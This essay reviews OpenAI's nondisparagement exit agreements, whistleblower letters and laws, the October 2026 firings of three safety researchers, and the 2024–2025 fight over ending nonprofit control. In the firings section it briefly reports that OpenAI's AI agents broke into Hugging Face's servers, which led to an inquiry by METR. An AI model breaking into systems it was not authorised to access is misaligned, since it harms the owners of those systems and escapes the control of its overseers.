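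Some people defended Altman by saying that the scheme was bound to come out, and that someone so shrewd would never have risked such a scandal. Mowshowitz no longer gave much weight to arguments of this kind. He also pointed out that the scheme had worked for years and might have kept working if Kokotajlo had signed.

### The release of former staff

OpenAI announced on 22 May that it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to disparage the employee. Piper later said this exception covered Sutskever and probably the OpenAI staff who had left to lead Anthropic. If so, some of the people who knew most about the company were still bound by their agreements.

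In *OpenAI: Fallout*, Mowshowitz called the release necessary but not sufficient. He doubted that an email could bind OpenAI without a new contract, and noted that the company said only that it did not "intend" to enforce the old terms. The memo to former staff did not mention tender offers. OpenAI had told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but Mowshowitz pointed out that this did not promise the same price regardless of what they had signed. He also worried that OpenAI claimed a right to buy back units at "fair market value", which it officially put at $0.

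Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who led research at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had signed the agreement and received a release. She supported his legal doubt by noting that the original agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both sides. But the emails varied, and another former employee received one with the wording "is releasing you", which is firmer than a statement of intent.

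At first, it was also unclear how many people OpenAI had released from the agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, only five of whom had publicly reported being released. It proposed that former staff who were free to speak should say so, which would make the silence of anyone still bound more noticeable.

Piper replied in the comments that she was "quite confident the contract has been widely retracted". About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the announcement had since told her they were released from it, and many others had confirmed the same. No one had told her they were left out. People who left before 2019 did not always get an email, but they could get a release by asking.

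Her evidence is much better than the count of five. One former employee said he had kept quiet because the NDA, which barred him from disclosing its existence, still seemed to forbid him from saying he had ever been bound by it. He had to ask OpenAI's human resources department for permission to announce that he had been released. Mowshowitz was right that the release left legal gaps, but there is little sign that OpenAI exploited them. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had also changed its rules so that current and former staff could take part in tender offers on equal terms.

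### Legal doubts and ordinary practice

Several lawyers thought the old agreement would fail in court anyway. A contract normally needs consideration, meaning each side gives the other something of value, but OpenAI was offering departing employees only the units they already owned. Courts also dislike surprise terms, and people don't usually understand a general release to include a lifelong ban on criticism.

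A lawyer who writes as Vilfredo's Ghost made both arguments and admitted two weaknesses in them. The papers employees signed on joining might define "general release" in an unusual way, or OpenAI might offer something extra in return for the employee's promise, such as its own promise not to disparage the employee. So the mutual agreements that OpenAI kept in force were probably the ones courts were most likely to enforce.

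Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that if OpenAI had never intended to cancel anyone's equity, as it now said in its defence, then people had gained nothing by signing and the contracts might be void. Another commenter warned that a good legal argument doesn't guarantee winning in court. The engineer with $2 million would have to pay for the case and risk losing it, so the threat could deter criticism even if the contract was void.

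Mowshowitz also included the views of a lawyer who drafted employment agreements for a living and had contacted him to argue that OpenAI's conduct was mostly standard. The lawyer thought that people who receive equity should expect a nondisparagement clause, and would have been surprised if Anthropic did not use them too. But the lawyer would not defend turning a release of claims into a lifelong secret ban on criticism, and thought a seven-day deadline was seriously wrong.

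The guess about Anthropic was partly right. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged in July 2024 that Anthropic had routinely put nondisparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. Severance is extra pay that a company offers in return for a signature, which is different from threatening equity that people have already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called that kind of threat "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

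### What silence could still show

Mowshowitz argued that former employees' silence was no reassurance, and a hypothetical example supports him. Suppose that half of all leavers have serious concerns, that half of those would speak up if they were free to, and that the other leavers have nothing to say. Without an agreement, the chance that a silent leaver is worried is one in three. If the agreement means that only 5 per cent of the worried leavers speak, the chance rises to 49 per cent. That is almost the same as the 50 per cent chance for any leaver, so silence gives outsiders almost no information.

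Former employees' silence under these agreements is not evidence of hidden wrongdoing, and Mowshowitz went too far when he wrote that the practice "forces us to assume the worst". He also thought it plausible that Altman's firing in November 2023 would have stuck if everyone had been free to speak. This is doubtful because nearly all of the staff signed a letter of protest before they had signed any exit papers, though former employees who were free to speak might have changed some of their minds.

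Other pressures probably did more than the nondisparagement clause to keep people quiet. Barnes said that fear of losing money had never affected her decisions and that she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought people were held back more by confidentiality agreements, the informal ways a company can punish critics, and many researchers' wish to look neutral. Jacob Hilton, another former employee who had signed, thought that some people felt quite constrained by the clause and that others might never have noticed it.

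*OpenAI: Fallout* ended with advice against working at OpenAI, even on safety. One reader quoted Mowshowitz's praise for Altman from two months earlier and asked for a retrospective on where his judgement had gone wrong. Another pointed out that he had followed the praise with a warning not to trust what Altman said. The warning holds up well, but the first reader's request was reasonable, because Mowshowitz had treated Altman's dishonesty as compatible with good intentions about AI risk and never explained in the post why his view had changed.

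### From the "Right to Warn" letter to new laws

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism over risks, encourage open discussion, and create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. If those routes failed, they wanted staff to be able to go public without retaliation.

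According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, members of the group accused OpenAI of putting profit and growth first and of using its exit agreements to keep workers quiet. Kokotajlo said the company was "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. These accusations included few specifics, though anyone still bound by confidentiality would struggle to provide them.

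Mowshowitz covered the letter in *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, together with Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his firing that April. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback, after removing what he considered sensitive.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and seek permission before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policy protected legally permitted disclosures. Securities rules forbid companies to obstruct reports to the SEC, so the complaint did not depend on whether the contracts were enforceable.

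Mowshowitz cited the exit agreements as a reason for the whistleblower protections in SB 1047, a California bill that failed. The state adopted narrower protections in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law protects staff who assess or manage the most serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act on it.

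### The firings of October 2026

Those protections do not cover going to an independent organisation, which the 2024 letter had asked for. At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety group.

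Nolan quoted Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who said that California law protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that would cover this case and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He did not conclude from this that the firings were justified.

The two sides disagree about the reason for the firings, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few details. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in after its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for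 sharing AI models. He said talking to METR was his job, and Nolan reported that Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the inquiry.

Balesni had been working with other companies to keep advanced AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Aschenbrenner had said much the same of himself two years earlier. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

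Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule on confidential information while trying to make AI safer, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. How true each account is depends on what the three shared and whether they had permission. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect.

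The researchers posted their letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied publicly the next morning, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The exit agreement of early 2024 would have forbidden them to publish the letter. Their complaint was that people still at the company might now be less willing to disagree openly about safety.

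## Murati, Brundage and the plan to end nonprofit control

On 25 September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit board's control of the company. Its main business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake. Altman would receive equity for the first time, and the company hoped to remove the limit on investors' profits. Reuters' unnamed sources said the new company could be worth $150 billion.

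Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, resigned the same day, as did Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research. Altman told staff that Murati had given him the news only that morning. He said the three had decided "independently of each other and amicably", and that her timing made it sensible to announce everything at once. According to Altman, her reasons for leaving so abruptly were that there was never a good time, a slower exit would have leaked, and she wanted to go while OpenAI was doing well.

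Altman's account explains how three separate decisions could become public on one day, but not why Murati chose that day. Mowshowitz found the timing suggestive, though he wrote that her real reason "could be actual anything", and the evidence doesn't support a much firmer conclusion.

### The argument of "The Mask Comes Off"

Mowshowitz responded in his weekly roundup, *AI #83: The Mask Comes Off* (2024). He argued that giving up control of the company contradicted the charity's purpose, and that nobody had explained how it would serve the mission. In 2015 OpenAI's founders had promised to work for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and Altman had said that a nonprofit could do what was best for the world because it had no shareholders to enrich.

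Mowshowitz concluded that the directors would commit a "blatant breach" of their fiduciary duties, their legal obligations to the charity, if they agreed to end nonprofit control. He presumed that Altman had chosen them because they would agree. Almost everyone who had opposed Altman or worked on safety had left, so Mowshowitz saw nobody inside OpenAI who could stop the plan. He therefore thought the public needed laws because it could not rely on AI companies' promises or corporate structures.

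Mowshowitz moves too quickly from the nonprofit's purpose to a breach of duty. OpenAI could argue, as it later did, that building AGI takes enormous amounts of capital and that a charity unable to raise it will not have much influence over AGI. A charity's directors may also sell something valuable if the sale serves its purpose and the price is fair. In September 2024 nobody outside OpenAI knew the price, so Mowshowitz had good reason for suspicion but could not yet show a breach.

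Mowshowitz also overstated how many of Altman's opponents had left. He wrote that only Altman remained from the old pictures of OpenAI's leaders, but Greg Brockman was still with the company, though on leave. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, was still on the board. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman in 2023, but there was no sign that McGrew or Zoph had opposed him. McGrew had delivered the refusals when the Superalignment team asked for more compute, so it was odd to list him among the departed safety advocates.

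Zoph called his exit a personal decision and thanked Altman for his support. He later joined Murati's new company, Thinking Machines Lab, and returned to OpenAI in January 2026. His return makes it less likely that he opposed Altman when he left, but it isn't evidence about Murati's reasons for leaving.

### SB 1047

The news broke five days before California Governor Gavin Newsom had to decide on SB 1047. The bill covered developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers and let the state sue developers whose violations caused serious harm. OpenAI opposed it.

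Mowshowitz called the restructuring news "the strongest closing argument I can imagine" for signing SB 1047. He argued that opponents of regulation were asking the public to trust companies to govern themselves, while OpenAI was about to discard the best-known example of such self-governance. He urged Californians to mention the plan when they called the governor's office.

This is a good argument against relying on voluntary structures, but a weaker one for SB 1047. The bill would have regulated how companies built and tested models, but it would not have stopped a charity from giving up control of a company.

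Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that AI needed enforceable rules, so evidence that companies break their promises was not relevant to his objection.

### Dean Ball's reply

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed SB 1047, answered Mowshowitz that week in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He accused the safety community of cynically seizing the narrative whenever there was drama at OpenAI. He pointed out that Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were already public benefit corporations. Anthropic had made safety central to its research and marketing, and Musk supported SB 1047, so Ball could not see how OpenAI's adopting the same structure revealed hidden intentions.

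Ball had long expected such a restructuring and doubted it meant much for safety or security. He thought it might even improve OpenAI's governance, because nonprofit governance law is less developed and less robust than ordinary corporate law. He also thought that someone who expects superintelligent machines to kill everyone should have stronger arguments for a bill than a corporate restructuring and some departures.

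Ball granted that Murati's sudden exit "raises eyebrows", but noted that senior executives often leave Silicon Valley companies and that working at OpenAI was surely exhausting. He suggested that Altman might have pushed McGrew and Zoph out, or that OpenAI might now see AGI as a matter of engineering, deals and geopolitics, a job its scientific leaders did not want. He offered this only as one of many explanations that fitted the facts. A reader added that McGrew's farewell note had cited the release of o1, OpenAI's new reasoning model, as a natural point to stop.

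Ball is right about the resignations, although Mowshowitz had largely conceded the point about Murati and, as Ball acknowledged, had not directly tied the exits to the restructuring. The comparison with Anthropic and xAI does not answer the main objection. Neither company was controlled by a charity that was giving up its control. People had donated money to OpenAI as a nonprofit, and its board held the company on behalf of the public. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, written by an anonymous outsider who had studied the deal, explains why the directors owed the charity a fair price for what it gave up. Other companies' use of the same legal form has no bearing on whether OpenAI's charity was getting that price.

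His point about corporate law is true, but it leaves out whom that law protects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. By contrast, state attorneys general enforce charities' duties on the public's behalf, and they turned out to have considerable leverage over OpenAI.

### What was the nonprofit's stake worth?

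OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and reportedly promised the investors that it would change its structure within two years, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. The nonprofit would reportedly get a stake worth about $37.5 billion, a quarter of a company valued at $150 billion.

Mowshowitz discussed the price of ending nonprofit control that month in *The Mask Comes Off: At What Price?* (2024). The nonprofit was giving up control of the company and a claim on its future profits. Since 2019 OpenAI had capped what investors could earn, limiting the first investors to 100 times their money. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Matt Levine, a finance columnist at Bloomberg, estimated that the caps would let investors take about $272 billion in total.

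A simplified calculation, in which investors are paid first and the value of control is left out, shows why the nonprofit's claim is so hard to price.

| OpenAI's total profits | Nonprofit's old claim (everything above $272 billion) | A 25 per cent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | Nothing | $37.5 billion |
| $363 billion | $91 billion | $91 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $250 billion |
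| $3 trillion | $2,728 billion | $750 billion |

If OpenAI were certain to earn $150 billion, the nonprofit would do well out of the exchange, because its old claim would pay nothing. But investors were betting on a small chance of enormous earnings. If OpenAI had a one in ten chance of earning $1.5 trillion and would otherwise earn nothing, it would still be worth $150 billion on average. The nonprofit's old claim would average about $123 billion, while a 25 per cent stake would average only $37.5 billion.

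This supports Mowshowitz's view that a fair share was more than half, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* later cited. The result depends on how speculative OpenAI's value was and on the size of the caps. Mowshowitz thought Levine's figure was too low, and higher caps would leave less for the nonprofit. But in the one-in-ten example, caps of $500 billion would still leave the nonprofit with two-thirds of the company's value.

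The nonprofit's control over OpenAI is harder to price. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the nonprofit mattered because it was inside the company developing AI and could try to make that work safe. Without control, it would resemble an ordinary corporate foundation that hands out grants. She doubted that any sum could make up for losing that control.

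Buyers of ordinary companies typically pay an extra 20 to 30 per cent of the company's value for control, and sometimes as much as 70 per cent, according to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*. For a $150 billion company, that would be $30 billion to $105 billion. Even $30 billion would have used up most of the reported $37.5 billion, leaving little to pay for the lost profits.

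In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board refused. Musk was suing OpenAI and ran a competitor, so he had reasons to make the conversion expensive, but his bid still made it harder to defend a price of around $40 billion.

### Brundage and the AGI Readiness team

Miles Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years. He led its AGI Readiness team and advised executives and the board.

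In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage gave three main reasons for his departure. First, he wanted to publish on more topics than OpenAI's review process allowed. He considered some limits on publishing reasonable for a company and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and for people to see him as independent. Finally, he had already told the company's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do, so he expected to achieve more from outside.

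He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. People widely quoted this as a departing insider's warning, but he added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute it. He thought that whether the labs and the world were on course to be ready in time depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems proved to be.

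When he left, Brundage encouraged most people who could work at OpenAI to do so, especially on safety and security. The company offered to fund his planned nonprofit and to give it free use of OpenAI's models and early access to new ones. It also assured him that it would not review his work before publication. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to.

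Brundage's team disbanded when he left. Its economic researchers moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other members joined various teams. He was handing some projects to Joshua Achiam's new mission alignment team. Fortune (2024) connected Brundage's frustration over publishing with Altman's anger at Helen Toner's article a year earlier. The comparison is loose, since Toner was a director criticising her own company and Brundage described a general process.

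Mowshowitz was unusually restrained. In his first reaction he called the announcement thoughtful but worried that OpenAI badly needed Brundage's voice. He also found it hard to reconcile Brundage's decision to leave with his advice that others join. His best explanation was that Brundage thought technical safety work belonged inside the labs and policy work was better done outside. Brundage's post makes roughly that distinction.

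A week later, in *AI #88* (2024), Mowshowitz repeated that Brundage might have made a mistake by giving up such a position. He thought closing the team probably did reduce OpenAI's work on readiness, but he asked for a measured response. He argued that if critics punish a company for closing a team with a reassuring name, other companies will learn not to create one, or to keep it in name only. Reorganisations also sometimes help, with the work continuing elsewhere.

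One reader suspected that OpenAI had sidelined Brundage's team before he resigned. If so, he gave up less influence by resigning than Mowshowitz assumed. Brundage's own account offers a little support for this, since he says the economic researchers were on his team "until recently". But he never said that OpenAI had ignored or excluded him, and a team can lose some staff to a new department without losing its influence.

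Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage on policy, left soon afterwards and told colleagues that she saw no place for her to continue that work at OpenAI. The mission alignment team that took over some of the projects lasted less than two years. Mowshowitz's guess that the closure was a real change has held up fairly well.

### From the first plan to the final deal

OpenAI published its restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the nonprofit would hold shares in the new corporation, and that OpenAI had been in talks with regulators in California and Delaware. The attorneys general of those two states oversee the nonprofit, so OpenAI needed them not to object.

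On 5 May 2025, after further discussions with both offices, the company dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. The business would still become a public benefit corporation without profit caps. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) said this left Altman "only partway toward his goal".

Mowshowitz was wary of the reversal. In *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* (2025), he complained that OpenAI had said only that the nonprofit's future stake would be large. Taylor put the stake at more than $100 billion that September in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

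| | Old structure | Plan reported in autumn 2024 | Final deal, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nonprofit board | Nonprofit loses control | Nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | All profits above the caps | About 25 per cent, worth $37.5 billion | 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years |
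| Investors' profits | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Altman's equity | None | Yes | Reportedly none |

Mowshowitz described the 2024 plan accurately, but he was too quick to declare a "total victory" for Altman on control. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), he admitted that the new terms were better than he had expected. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can halt a model's release without formal justification. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission.

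He doubted that these powers would last. The same people sat on both boards at first, as Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* had noted in May, and the agreement required only two of the nonprofit's directors to be off the company's board within a year. The nonprofit also lost its direct power to dismiss the chief executive, which the board had used in November 2023. It would now have to persuade the company's directors to act or replace them first, and that extra step could matter a great deal in a fast-moving crisis. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control illusory because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business.

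OpenAI's board gave up some power over Microsoft too. The old contract let the board decide when the company had built AGI, and Microsoft would then lose access to OpenAI's technology. The new terms require an independent panel to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to models, including those built after AGI, until 2032.

The financial terms support Mowshowitz's 2024 complaint much better. The nonprofit's share of OpenAI barely changed, and its stake rose from $37.5 billion to $130 billion almost entirely because the company's valuation had risen from $150 billion to $500 billion. Mowshowitz accepted that new investors might refuse caps, but he saw no reason to lift them for those who had already invested on those terms. One reader replied that everyone who had invested since Altman's firing was betting on OpenAI becoming a normal company, and that without the change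 the nonprofit's claim might have been worth less than 26 per cent.

Mowshowitz put the loss at more than $250 billion and perhaps over $500 billion. The lower figure implies that the nonprofit's old claim was worth at least $380 billion, or 76 per cent of the company, which is possible if most of OpenAI's value lay in the chance of extreme success. The higher figure implies a claim worth more than the entire company at its current valuation, so it makes sense only if investors were pricing OpenAI far too low. He called the transfer "theft", though both attorneys general allowed it.

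Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI promised its nonprofit would spend $25 billion on health and on making society resilient to AI. Mowshowitz thought the health work was worthwhile but outside the nonprofit's mission. The spending looks like the grant-making role Chan Loui had predicted, although the nonprofit also kept powers that an ordinary corporate foundation would not have.

The decisions by the attorneys general weaken Mowshowitz's claim that the directors would plainly breach their duties, at least as applied to the final deal. No court tested the original plan, because OpenAI abandoned it under pressure from officials who could have challenged it. That outcome fits his argument that outside enforcement works better than trusting a company's promises. But the officials relied on existing charity law and won these concessions after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

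Mowshowitz saw Musk's lawsuit as the last major obstacle to the deal. When the judge dismissed Musk's claims in 2026, the restructuring stood. The trial did not settle whether 26 per cent had been a fair price.
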